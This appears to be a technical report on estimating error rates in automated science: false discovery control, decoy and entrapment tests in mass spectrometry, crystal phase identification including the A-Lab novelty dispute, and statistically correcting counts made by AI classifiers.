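A 5% false alarm rate that is acceptable for one reading produces many false detections when an instrument checks thousands of channels. Suppose it examines 10,000 channels, 100 of which contain a real signal exactly at the detection limit. With a threshold at the critical level, it finds 95 of the 100 signals and also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 empty channels. Of the 590 flagged channels, only 16% contain a real signal. In the terms introduced earlier, a prior of 1% and a Bayes factor of 19 give a posterior of 16%.

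The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of channels. That leaves at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm in the batch, but here it would find only about 13 of the 100 signals. Missing the other 87 or so is a large loss if the next step is an easy follow-up test that can weed out a few false alarms.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported detections that are false. Nobody can observe it directly in a real batch, so their method limits its average over hypothetical repeats of the experiment, which is the FDR. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works as follows:

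1. For each of the m channels, calculate a p-value, the probability that an empty channel would give a reading at least this high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than k × q / m, where q is the chosen FDR.
4. Report the channels ranked 1 to k.

The limit in step 3 comes from estimating the share of passing channels that are empty. With a p-value threshold of t, at most about m × t empty channels pass by chance. If k channels pass in total, the false share is about m × t / k, which is below q when t is below k × q / m.

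Here is a small example with ten channels and q = 5%. The four p-values not shown are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

The procedure reports the channel at rank 3, even though its p-value is above the limit for that rank, because rank 5 passes. Code that stops at the first failure would report only two channels.

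The procedure would report signals in about 43 of the 10,000 channels, two of them false. It would miss more than half of the real signals because they are weak, and changing the threshold would not fix that. Measuring each channel four times would halve the random noise, and the same procedure would then find nearly all 100 real signals, along with about five false ones.

An AI research system can easily undo this protection by filtering first. Suppose an agent saves only the 590 channels with p-values below 5% to a file, and a later script applies the procedure to that file with m = 590. The limit for the last channel is then 590 × 5% / 590 = 5%, so all 590 pass. The script reports an FDR of 5%, although 84% of the detections on its list are false. The count m has to include every channel the system examined.

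The procedure also needs correct p-values. If edge wells read 4% high and the null distribution ignores this, the procedure will report edge wells as detections. The channels' errors must be independent or related in certain mild ways. The 5% is an average over the whole list, so the most surprising entries can be wrong far more often. The procedure covers one batch of hypotheses, so a system that keeps adding more needs other methods.

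### Counting decoys in mass spectrometry

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, is an example of detection without reliable p-values. Laboratories cut proteins into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them up and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. Software then searches a database for the peptide that best explains each spectrum. Every search returns a best match, even when the peptide that produced the spectrum is not in the database, so researchers have to decide which match scores are high enough to believe.

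Target-decoy estimation answers it with deliberate nonsense. The software adds a decoy to the database for each real (target) peptide, usually by reversing or shuffling its sequence. A wrong match should land on a decoy at least as often as on a target, so the number of decoys above a score threshold estimates the number of false targets above it. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, give the rule as the longest list for which

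(D + 1) / T ≤ α

where D is the number of decoys, T is the number of targets and α is the chosen FDR, customarily 1%. A list with 10,000 targets and 99 decoys just passes at 1%. The added 1 matters for short lists, since even with no decoys a list needs at least 100 targets to pass.

Machine-learned scoring can break the assumption that decoys and false targets score alike. Modern search software calculates many features for each match, such as how well the fragment intensities agree with a prediction, and trains a classifier on them to separate targets from decoys. It often then uses the same decoys to estimate the error rate. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing proteomic discovery through optimized multi-stage scoring and deep learning-enhanced open search* that a flexible classifier can learn quirks of the decoys and rank them lower, while false targets stay near the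 top. Suppose a list of 10,000 targets contains 200 false ones. If the classifier has pushed 100 of the 200 corresponding decoys below the threshold, the software will report an FDR of 1% when the true rate is 2%.

### Testing the stated error rate with entrapment

An entrapment test is an external check on the software. The tester takes peptides that cannot be in the sample, such as shuffled sequences or peptides from an unrelated species, and adds them to the database labeled as ordinary targets, so the software can't treat them differently. Afterwards, the tester counts how many of these added peptides the software reported.

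The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Suppose the software reports 10,000 peptides at a stated FDR of 1%, and 80 of them are entrapment peptides. It is tempting to conclude that the real error rate is 0.8%. But if the database holds equal numbers of entrapment and original peptides, about as many wrong matches should have landed on the originals, where nobody can see them. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish two estimates:

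- The lower bound is E / (T + E), where E and T are the numbers of reported entrapment and original peptides. Here it is 0.8%.
- The "combined" upper bound is E × (1 + 1/r) / (T + E), where r is the ratio of entrapment to original peptides in the database. With r = 1, it is 1.6%.

A tool fails if the lower bound is above its stated rate and passes if the upper bound is below it. Bounds of 0.8% and 1.6% are inconclusive for a stated rate of 1%. Of the 17 published studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three used an entrapment estimate that could support a claim of valid control.

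The combined estimate is often too high, so Wen and colleagues devised a tighter upper bound that pairs each original peptide with its own shuffled version. A reported entrapment peptide counts as two errors if its original partner fell below the score threshold, three if the partner passed with a lower score than the entrapment peptide, and one otherwise.

Wen and colleagues tested this on a known mixture of 18 proteins, where the paired estimate closely followed the stated rate. Four established tools for the older data-dependent method, which mostly isolates one kind of peptide at a time, also came close to their stated rates. The results were worse for data-independent acquisition (DIA), in which the instrument breaks up many peptides together and their signals overlap. They ran three DIA tools at a stated FDR of 1%. The ranges below run from the lower bound to the paired upper bound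 for some of their ten datasets. For DIA-NN and Spectronaut, "peptides" means peptides in a particular charge state.

| Sample and level | DIA-NN | EncyclopeDIA | Spectronaut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yeast, peptides | 0.6–1.0% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.8–1.5% |
| Human, peptides | 0.9–1.7% | 0.7–1.2% | 0.7–1.3% |
| Human, proteins | 2.1–2.6% | 6.7–9.1% | 2.0–3.0% |
| Single cells, peptides | 2.3–4.7% | not tested | 3.8–7.6% |
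| Single cells, proteins | 2.0–3.5% | not tested | 3.0–5.6% |

None of the tools kept its error rate to 1% throughout. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported up to 48% more peptides than it would have with a threshold set by the entrapment test. These inflated counts also distort comparisons between tools, because the tool that most underestimates its error rate will seem to find the most peptides.

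Testing shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment peptides can be criticized as circular, since both may miss the same kinds of error. Wen and colleagues accept part of this criticism and note that shuffled sequences can't represent confusions between real peptides with similar spectra. The criticism affects the failures in the table less than the passes, because the failures are based on the lower bound, which requires only that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample.

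A good result on one dataset is also weak evidence about another. *Carafe enables high quality in silico spectral library generation*, a later paper on a program that predicts peptide spectra, put the upper bound for DIA-NN at 1.00% to 1.09% on a human dataset, almost exactly the stated rate. Laboratories can check their own settings with ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, an early-stage community benchmark that so far accepts only DIA-NN output from three runs of human plasma.

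### Keeping the training and the error count apart

Some of the errors come from how the classifier learns. *Disc-Hub* (Yu, Wu and Song, 2025) compared four classifiers and three ways of training them, using peptides from the plant *Arabidopsis* as entrapment in human samples. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, exceeded the stated error rate on blood plasma when they trained on matches that they later scored. Under one of the training schemes, they also exceeded it on single cells. Both kinds of sample yield few detections, which makes overfitting easier. Training on four-fifths of the matches and scoring the remaining fifth, in rotation, kept the measured error rate below the stated one for every classifier and found about as many peptides.

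Yu and colleagues measured only a lower bound on the rate. Their database had about 0.8 plant proteins for every human one, so the true rate could be about 2% where they measured 0.9%. Their evidence that the other training methods fail is therefore stronger than their evidence that rotation works.

Another solution is to withhold some decoys from the classifier. Qian and colleagues' search tool, pFind+, trains on half of the decoys and counts errors with the other half, doubling the count to make up for the missing ones. They adapted the idea from *How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search* (Freestone, Käll and colleagues, 2025). The version in that paper has a mathematical proof of FDR control and usually reports only slightly fewer peptides than the standard software.

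In pFind+'s entrapment test, the database had four entrapment peptides for every five originals, so a true false discovery rate of 1% should have produced about 0.44% entrapment peptides. The results were close to that. pFind+ also found 25% more peptides than its predecessor in a sample of human HeLa cells. But peptides with one common chemical change, deamidation of asparagine, had a clearly higher error rate than the list as a whole. Deamidation shifts the mass by only about one unit, so it is easy to mistake for something else. A biologist who studied only deamidated peptides therefore could not rely on the overall 1% figure.

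Filtering can make the entrapment test unreliable, as well as the decoy count. Searches of very large databases, such as those of gut bacteria, often run in two steps. The software searches everything, keeps the proteins with some evidence, and searches again among those. Proteins that are really in the sample pass this filter easily, but decoys and entrapment proteins pass only by chance, so too few of them remain to reveal the second search's errors. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, simulated 100 such datasets with known answers, and the ordinary entrapment test passed searches whose true error rate was too high.

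Their remedy is to tie each protein to its entrapment and decoy partners during filtering, so that the software keeps or discards them together. On two sets of human gut data, two-step searches with this filtering found 26% and 52% more peptides than a single search, and the estimated error rate was close to the stated one. An agent that adds a filter to speed up a tested pipeline should therefore rerun the entrapment test and make sure that the filter treats its controls the same way as the real candidates.

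## Working out what a detected signal is

A peak far above the detection threshold shows that something in the powder scattered the X-rays, but several substances may have a peak at that angle. If two of them produce nearly the same pattern, even a much longer scan may not distinguish them. The system then has to compare possible explanations for the peak, and its answer depends on which ones it considered.

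### How software identifies a crystal

Chemists call each crystalline substance in a powder a phase, and one powder often contains several. Since the 1930s they have identified phases by looking up the strongest peaks in tables of known substances. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, describe a program that starts with a modern version of this method. It compares the measured peaks with those that a known phase should produce, and scores the phase by the intensity of the peaks in four groups:

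score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured

Missing peaks appear in the measurement but not in the phase's predicted pattern, and extra peaks are predicted but not measured. Suppose the measured peaks add up to 100 units, of which 80 match, 10 are at the right angle but have very different heights, and 10 are missing. If the phase also predicts 6 units of extra peaks, its score is (80 + 10 − 1 − 3) / 100 = 0.86. The score subtracts only a tenth of the missing units, because a second phase could explain them, but half of the extra units, because no second phase can make a predicted peak disappear.

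Peak matching is quick, so Dara uses it to draw up a shortlist. It then tests the shortlist by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the whole pattern from the positions of the atoms and adjusts the model until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. The adjustable quantities include the background, the height of the powder in its holder, the dimensions of the crystal, the widths of the peaks and the share of each phase. The usual measure of misfit is the weighted profile residual:

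Rwp = √[ Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ yᵢ² ]

Here, yᵢ is the measured count at each angle, cᵢ is the calculated count, and the weight wᵢ is usually one divided by the variance of the count.

A low Rwp means that the model can reproduce the pattern, but it does not rule out models that nobody tried. Rwp also depends on the number of counts in the scan. Photon noise alone would give a perfect model an Rwp of about 5% if the counts average 400, and 2% if they average 2,500. A strong background raises the counts and so lowers Rwp without adding information about the crystal.

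Rival models often fit well because X-rays scatter from electrons, and neighbouring elements in the periodic table have almost the same number of them. Refinement can also adjust the dimensions of a model crystal slightly so that its peaks line up with the measured ones. When Fei and colleagues heated chromium oxide with manganese oxide, Dara found two matching compounds with different proportions of the metals. Their crystals have repeat distances of 8.435 and 8.479 ångströms, and the fitted value was 8.454. The powder probably had an intermediate composition, but a program that tried only one of the compounds could have found a good fit and reported that compound.

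### The A-Lab's 41 "novel" compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley set out to make compounds that had only been predicted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard collection of measured structures. Machine-learning models proposed recipes based on the literature, and robots mixed, heated and scanned the powders. The original paper claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

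Software also interpreted the patterns. A neural network identified the phases in each powder, and its confidence was the share of 100 randomly thinned copies of the network that agreed. A second program, trained by trial and error on eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, refined the fit. It was rewarded for lowering Rwp, regardless of whether a different set of phases would fit equally well. It could change a crystal's dimensions by up to 10%, according to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues. The two compounds in this report's first diffraction example differ by only 0.3%.

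Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly criticised the analysis soon after publication and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton for a fuller study. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was a new material.

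Their most common objection was about compositional disorder. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a salt crystal, instead of each having its own positions as in an ordered crystal. The usual calculations need a definite atom at every position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. It can therefore list an ordered version of a compound as a new prediction when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

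Leeman and colleagues found four problems among the 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the powder by weight.

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---:|
| No evidence for the predicted ordering, though a disordered version was known | 24 |
| Very poor fit | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
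| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

Some products had more than one problem, and only one had none.

In some cases, the diffraction pattern could show whether a product was the predicted ordered compound or a disordered mixture. The predicted ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ should have an extra peak near 21.1°, and the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit shrinks almost evenly as nickel is added, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. So the robot had mixed the right proportions, but the product was a disordered mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years.

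The ordered and disordered forms of MgTi₂NiO₆ have peaks at the same angles, and their peak heights differ only slightly. The known disordered form, with 2% nickel oxide as an impurity, fits the pattern adequately. Five other products looked like disordered lead compounds that chemists described in the 1980s.

A good fit with a known compound doesn't rule out a new one, and Leeman and colleagues accept that very careful measurement might reveal an ordered form of MgTi₂NiO₆. They argue that whoever claims a new material has to show that known ones explain the data less well. The known candidates should include the starting materials, likely contaminants and every known compound that could form from the ingredients. This burden of proof is reasonable when databases already hold so many compounds. The critique also has limits, because the group had to recover the measurements from published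 graphs, did not refit every pattern and said its fits could be improved.

The critics also praised the robots and the choice of recipes. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach deserved high-level publication but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, had replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with more data. He granted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

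In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and calling the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. Outside reviewers checked the re-analysis. The team also dropped Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and a success rate of 63%. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

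The 36 compounds in the correction are a different set from the 36 in the critique, and the two counts conflict less directly than they appear to. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success and does not require the target to be the main product. Leeman and colleagues explained the pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as a mixture of two starting materials and two known compounds. One of those compounds, at 21% of the weight, has exactly the target's composition, but its zirconium and tin are disordered. A critic can call this result a failure to make anything new, while the A-Lab's team can say that the robot made some of its target.

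In the re-analysis, the team checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain the peaks, which the automated system had not done. The team reports that in the 36 confirmed cases, only fits that included the target were satisfactory. This supports the identifications, although the people who checked them had also made the original claim. It is not enough to support the claim of 41 new materials.

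Incomplete versions of the story still circulate. A summary line on the corrected paper still says that the A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, an opinion piece by Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), mentions the correction but not the 36 identifications it confirmed. An agent that read only one of these would get the case wrong, which is a reason to store each claim with its current status.

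### Keeping the rival fits

The A-Lab now uses Dara, which some of the same researchers built to find every combination of phases that fits a pattern. Dara starts with single phases and adds one at a time, refining each combination. It stops adding to a combination when another phase improves the fit by less than 2% or when the combination already has five phases. It groups phases with nearly identical patterns and reports all combinations that fit well, ranked by their residuals.

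The diffraction pattern of one powder made from lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen had four solutions, with Rwp values between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main phases. The third phase could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, a cobalt-aluminium oxide or a sodium-cobalt oxide, because each has a strong peak near 36.5° and the main phases hide most of its other peaks. A program that kept only the solution with the lowest Rwp would have discarded three others that fit almost as well.

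Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders. From eight-minute scans, Dara identified every phase in all 20 mixtures, while the commercial program Jade did so in 18. From two-minute scans, Dara succeeded with 18 and Jade with 16. The products of real reactions were harder to identify. A human expert, who could see Dara's suggestions, accounted for all the peaks in 16 of 20 patterns, compared with 15 for Dara and 7 for Jade. This second test is a weaker measure of accuracy, since the wrong phases can also account for every peak.

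Dara ranks possible fits quickly, with a median analysis time of 89 seconds, less than a typical scan takes. But the ranking gives no probabilities, and the difference between an Rwp of 2.20% and one of 2.33% does not make one solution much more likely than the other. Dara also uses little chemical knowledge, so it may propose metallic sodium in a powder that has been sitting in air. If the true phase is missing from the database, Dara returns a poor fit or none at all, as happened with a family of lithium-manganese-titanium oxides. The error is harder to notice when the missing phase resembles a listed one, because the fit can look good.

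### What the lithium halide laboratory told its agents

Finding the rival fits helps only if the next stage receives them. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used Dara in a second Berkeley laboratory, which works inside a sealed glovebox because its materials react with air. In late 2025 the laboratory made 352 samples of lithium chloride compounds that might conduct ions in solid batteries. Agents based on GPT-5 designed most of the samples, aiming for a crystal structure called spinel.

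The laboratory kept only the fit with the lowest Rwp for each sample. It gave the agents the name of each phase, its share of the weight and its space group (a description of the crystal's symmetry), along with the Rwp. The record for each sample included the intended composition, the heating temperature, the measured conductivity and a short note by another language model on the experiment's purpose and results.

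One of the best conductors contained manganese, iron, yttrium and indium, but 15% to 30% of the powder by weight was a different phase, either Li₃YCl₆ or Li₃InCl₆, both of which are known to conduct well. An agent suggested that this impurity might explain part of the high conductivity. The agents tried to remove it but never managed to while keeping the conductivity high. If the record had listed only "spinel" and not the weight shares, they would have had little reason to suspect the impurity.

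The Rwp was less informative because it can show that a fit is bad but not that several solutions fit about equally well. For the six-element powder above, the agent would have received one of the four possible minor phases and an Rwp of about 2.2%, but nothing to indicate that the other three fit nearly as well. Passing on the next few solutions and their residuals would have solved this and added only a few lines of text.

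The search settings also gave the target spinel an advantage. For most of the campaign, the limit on one peak-broadening parameter was eight times higher for the spinel than for any other phase. There may be a good physical reason for this, but it lets the spinel fit broad peaks that other phases cannot. Repeating some fits with the same limits for every candidate would show whether the identification changes.

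The researchers later checked all the patterns by hand and found that the software had identified the main phases correctly. Its errors were fitting several spinels to one peak and missing weak impurities. Such errors could affect the headline result, an increase in the success rate from 1.33% to 5.33%, because a sample counted as a success only if it was more than 80% spinel. There was one success among the first 75 samples the agents proposed and four among the last 75, so relabelling two or three samples could remove most of the improvement.

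### Probabilities over a list of candidates

Software that has to choose the next experiment may need a probability for each explanation. Chang, Ament and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research*, present a program called CrystalShift that calculates these by Bayesian model comparison. For each combination of phases M, the rule is

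P(M | data) = P(data | M) × P(M) / Σ P(data | M′) × P(M′)

where the sum covers every combination M′ on the list. The term P(data | M) averages over the possible crystal dimensions and peak widths instead of using only the best ones. A combination that fits only after a lot of adjustment therefore scores lower than one that fits over a wide range of settings.

Chang and colleagues tested the probabilities on 10,000 simulated patterns at each of three noise levels. They adjusted CrystalShift once, at the middle level, and its probabilities stayed close to the true success rates at the other two. Two neural-network methods had calibration errors 3 to 50 times larger, but they received a cruder adjustment, so the comparison somewhat favors CrystalShift. A bigger limitation is that every simulated powder contained one or two of five phases on the list. The test shows good calibration when the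 list is complete, but it didn't include cases where the true phase is missing.

Suppose a robot has made a powder that could be any of three phases. A is the target, B is a known compound with a similar structure, and C is a known by-product. Before the scan, all three are equally likely. In simulations, 36 of 100 powders of A produce fits like those observed, compared with 3 of 100 for B and 1 of 100 for C. The probability of A is then 36 / (36 + 3 + 1), or 90%.

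A fourth option is that the powder is none of these. If one powder in five is outside the list, there are 75 such powders for every 300 of A, B and C. If 16% of those 75 resemble A closely enough to produce the same fits, that makes 12 powders.

| What the powder is | Powders | With these fits | Three options | Four options |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, the target | 100 | 36 | 90% | 69% |
| B, a similar compound | 100 | 3 | 7.5% | 6% |
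| C, a by-product | 100 | 1 | 2.5% | 2% |
| None of these | 75 | 12 | – | 23% |

The probability of A falls to 69%, although the pattern has not changed and A is still 12 times as likely as B. The 90% was conditional on the list containing the true phase. Given the fits, the probability of that is 40 in 52, or 77%, and 77% of 90% is 69%. A program that reports the 90% without this condition treats the list as certain to contain the true phase.

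The fourth option needs two numbers that are hard to know, one of which is how often an unlisted phase would produce a pattern like A's. A laboratory can estimate this by removing known compounds from the database one at a time and checking how often another compound fits the removed one's pattern equally well, much as entrapment tests do for peptides. The estimate may be too low if the real unknowns are closely related to the target, as the disordered compounds in the A-Lab case were.

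The other number is how often the list is incomplete. In Dara's test on reaction products, the human expert could not explain every peak in 4 of 20 patterns, possibly because of unknown phases. That suggests a rate of 20%, but with so few patterns the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. In the example, the probability of A would be 84% at the low end of this range and 46% at the high end. Even a rough range is better than leaving out the possibility that the list is incomplete, because leaving it out sets its probability to zero.

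Making the list longer helps, but it can also lower accuracy. Maffettone, Banko and colleagues (2021), in *Crystallography companion agent for high-throughput materials discovery*, gave their neural-network program 31 possible phases for a set of nickel-cobalt-aluminium films instead of the 12 that were actually present. Its accuracy fell to 76%, but the correct phase was among its top three more than 90% of the time. A system that reports several candidates can therefore use a longer list than one that reports only the top candidate.

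### Adding a second assay

An independent assay adds information to the scan, which ranking fits or assigning them probabilities does not. For a powder, the obvious choice is an assay of chemical composition. Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDX) identifies elements by the X-rays they emit when electrons hit them. Maffettone and colleagues combined EDX results with the diffraction probabilities for their metal films. Diffraction alone did not reliably distinguish Ni₃Al from another phase with similar peak positions, and the composition data removed much of that ambiguity.

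In the three-phase example, suppose EDX finds the composition expected for A. EDX would give this result for 90% of the powders that are A, 10% of those that are B or C, and 20% of the unlisted ones. If the errors of the two methods are unrelated, the counts of 36, 3, 1 and 12 become 32.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 2.4. The probability of A rises from 69% to 92%, and "none of these" falls from 23% to 7%.

Szymanski and colleagues used this method on one of the A-Lab's failures, the target CaCr₂P₂O₉. The recipe called for 0.66 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, but they measured only 0.37 in the product. Some of the phosphate had apparently evaporated in the furnace, so no analysis of the diffraction pattern could have made the experiment a success.

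A second assay takes instrument time and often some manual handling, so it makes sense to first look at the remaining candidates and choose a test that would give different results for them. EDX usually gives an average over a large part of the sample, which may not match any of the phases in a mixture. It also can't distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of MgTi₂NiO₆, which contain the same elements in the same proportions. Similarly, the agents in the lithium halide laboratory often explained differences in conductivity by the ordering of the metal atoms, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check this.

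Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish elements that look alike in X-ray diffraction, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei. Leeman and colleagues cite an earlier study that used it to find partial ordering of nickel and zinc in a phosphate. But few laboratories have a neutron source, and a robot can't send every powder to one. For a powder like MgTi₂NiO₆, the system can report the composition and basic structure, and list the ordered and disordered forms as alternatives that the scan did not separate.

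## Using an AI model's output as a measurement

In many studies, the data come from an AI model instead of directly from an instrument. Image classifiers count crystals or cells in photographs, structure predictors supply protein shapes that nobody has measured, and language models sort texts by topic or opinion. A model's output needs an uncertainty like any other measurement, but no data sheet can supply one, so someone has to estimate it by comparing a sample of the outputs with the right answers.

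### Correcting a classifier's count

Suppose a robot tries to grow crystals in 10,000 small wells and photographs each one, and a classifier labels 18% of the photographs "crystal". Its sensitivity is the share of real crystals it finds, and its specificity is the share of empty wells it correctly labels as empty. If both are 90%, only 10% of the wells contain crystals. The 1,000 wells with crystals produce 900 correct labels, and the 9,000 empty wells produce 900 false ones. The general formula is

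true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 10%.

If the specificity is really 88%, the same 18% corresponds to a true share of 7.7%. Lowering the sensitivity to 88% instead changes the estimate much less, to 10.3%, because most wells are empty and most possible errors are therefore false positives.

The error rates are also measurements. If the laboratory estimated each of them from 200 hand-checked photographs, each has a standard uncertainty of 2.1 percentage points. By the propagation formula, the specificity then contributes 2.4 points of uncertainty to the true share, the sensitivity 0.3 and the labelled share 0.5. These combine to 2.5 points, so the result is 10% ± 2.5 points. Treating the labels as correct would give 18% ± 0.4 points. Checking 800 empty wells instead of 200 would reduce the uncertainty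 from 2.5 points to 1.3, whereas labelling another million photographs would barely reduce it.

The formula returns a negative share if the classifier labels fewer than 10% of the wells "crystal". A slightly negative value can be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means the error rates do not apply to these photographs.

### When the errors follow the thing studied

Comparing two groups doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the classifier only shrinks a real difference, so true shares of 10% and 20% become labelled shares of 18% and 26%. But a second solvent might leave streaks that look like crystals, lowering the specificity to 85%. If both solvents produce crystals in 10% of wells, the labelled shares are then 18% and 22.5%. With 10,000 photographs for each solvent, that false difference is eight times its standard uncertainty.

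The algebra in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) covers the general case. If Z is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and ε is the model's error, then in a large sample

estimated difference = true difference + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

A model's errors can average zero and still bias a result. If a model scores one group half a point too high and an equally large group half a point too low, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by a full point.

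High labeling accuracy does little to protect a study's conclusions from labeling errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the chance of a side effect. The true regression coefficient was 1.0, and the paper estimated it from the labels of three imperfect annotators.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---:|---:|
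| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the estimate closest to the true value. Its random errors still biased that estimate, because flipping yes-or-no labels makes the two groups look more alike.

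Yang and Wang also re-analysed a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American pupils. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on the pupils' writing about social studies. Eight language models graded the same essays, and their scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120B, did not give the effect closest to the human result. The effect was positive with all eight models, but in a second re-analysis, of Russian state television news, some models reversed the direction of the finding.

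### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine many AI labels with a small hand-checked sample. In the crystal example, suppose a person checks 500 photographs drawn at random, separate from the 10,000 unchecked ones.

1. Calculate the result from the unchecked AI labels, which is 18%.
2. Measure the bias on the checked sample. If the classifier labelled 45 empty wells "crystal" and missed 5 crystals, it counted 40 too many in 500, a bias of 8 points.
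3. Subtract the bias, which leaves 10%.
4. Combine the variances of the two parts:

u² = σ²(f) / N + σ²(f − Y) / n

Here f is the AI label (1 for "crystal", 0 for "empty"), Y is the true answer, N is the number of unchecked photographs and n is the number of checked ones. The standard uncertainty is 1.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The bias is calculated differently for a regression coefficient, but the principle is the same.

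This removes the bias whatever the classifier's quality, but it doesn't always add precision. The 500 checked photographs alone would give 10% ± 1.3, so using the classifier has made the result slightly less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the AI labels a weight between 0 and 1, in both the average and the bias correction. A weight of 0 ignores the AI labels, and the software chooses the weight that gives the result the smallest estimated variance. For the crystals, the best weight is 0.46. The table compares the uncertainties with those for a better classifier, with 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

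| Method | 90% / 90% classifier | 97% / 99% classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI labels alone | 0.38, but 8 points too high | 0.31, but 0.6 points too high |
| 500 hand checks alone | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Original method | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| *PPI++* | 1.06 | 0.55 |

With the weaker classifier, *PPI++* makes 500 hand checks worth about 800. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that the share of hand checks saved is roughly R², the share of the true variation that the predictions explain. R² is 39% here, which gives a similar answer. The rule becomes unreliable below about 20 checked cases. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that adding predictions from regions where the model is poor can make the result worse.

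The method assumes that the checked sample represents the unchecked cases. Suppose the person checks 250 photographs with each label, because "crystal" labels are more interesting. Half of the "crystal" labels are false, so the plain average of the errors is about 24 points, and subtracting it from the 18% labeled "crystal" gives an impossible −6%. The sample is still usable if the software weights each group by its share of all the photographs, 18% and 82%. The result is then 10% with an uncertainty of 0.8 points, which is smaller than the random sample gave. A laboratory can therefore choose which cases to check as long as it records each case's chance of selection and no chance is zero.

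These corrections don't work if the chance of a hand check depends on the true answer in an unknown way. Song, Kluger and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), using American housing data and making expensive houses more likely to have a known price. Every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the known prices.

The model also must not have been trained on the checked cases, since its errors on them would then be unusually small. When Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 houses and reused half of them to measure its bias, the 90% intervals for three of four coefficients contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. Training on separate houses raised this to about 90%. If there are too few checked cases for two separate sets, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) rotates them between training and checking,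 as Yu and colleagues did with their peptide matches. An AI research system that uses hand-checked labels to improve its classifier needs to either rotate them in this way or reserve some for checking.

### When conditions change

A correction measured on one batch may be wrong for the next. Suppose the laboratory measured its error rates and its 8-point bias on the first batch of crystals and applies them unchanged to two later batches. A better recipe has raised the true share to 30% in one batch, and a new lamp has lowered the specificity to 85% in the other.

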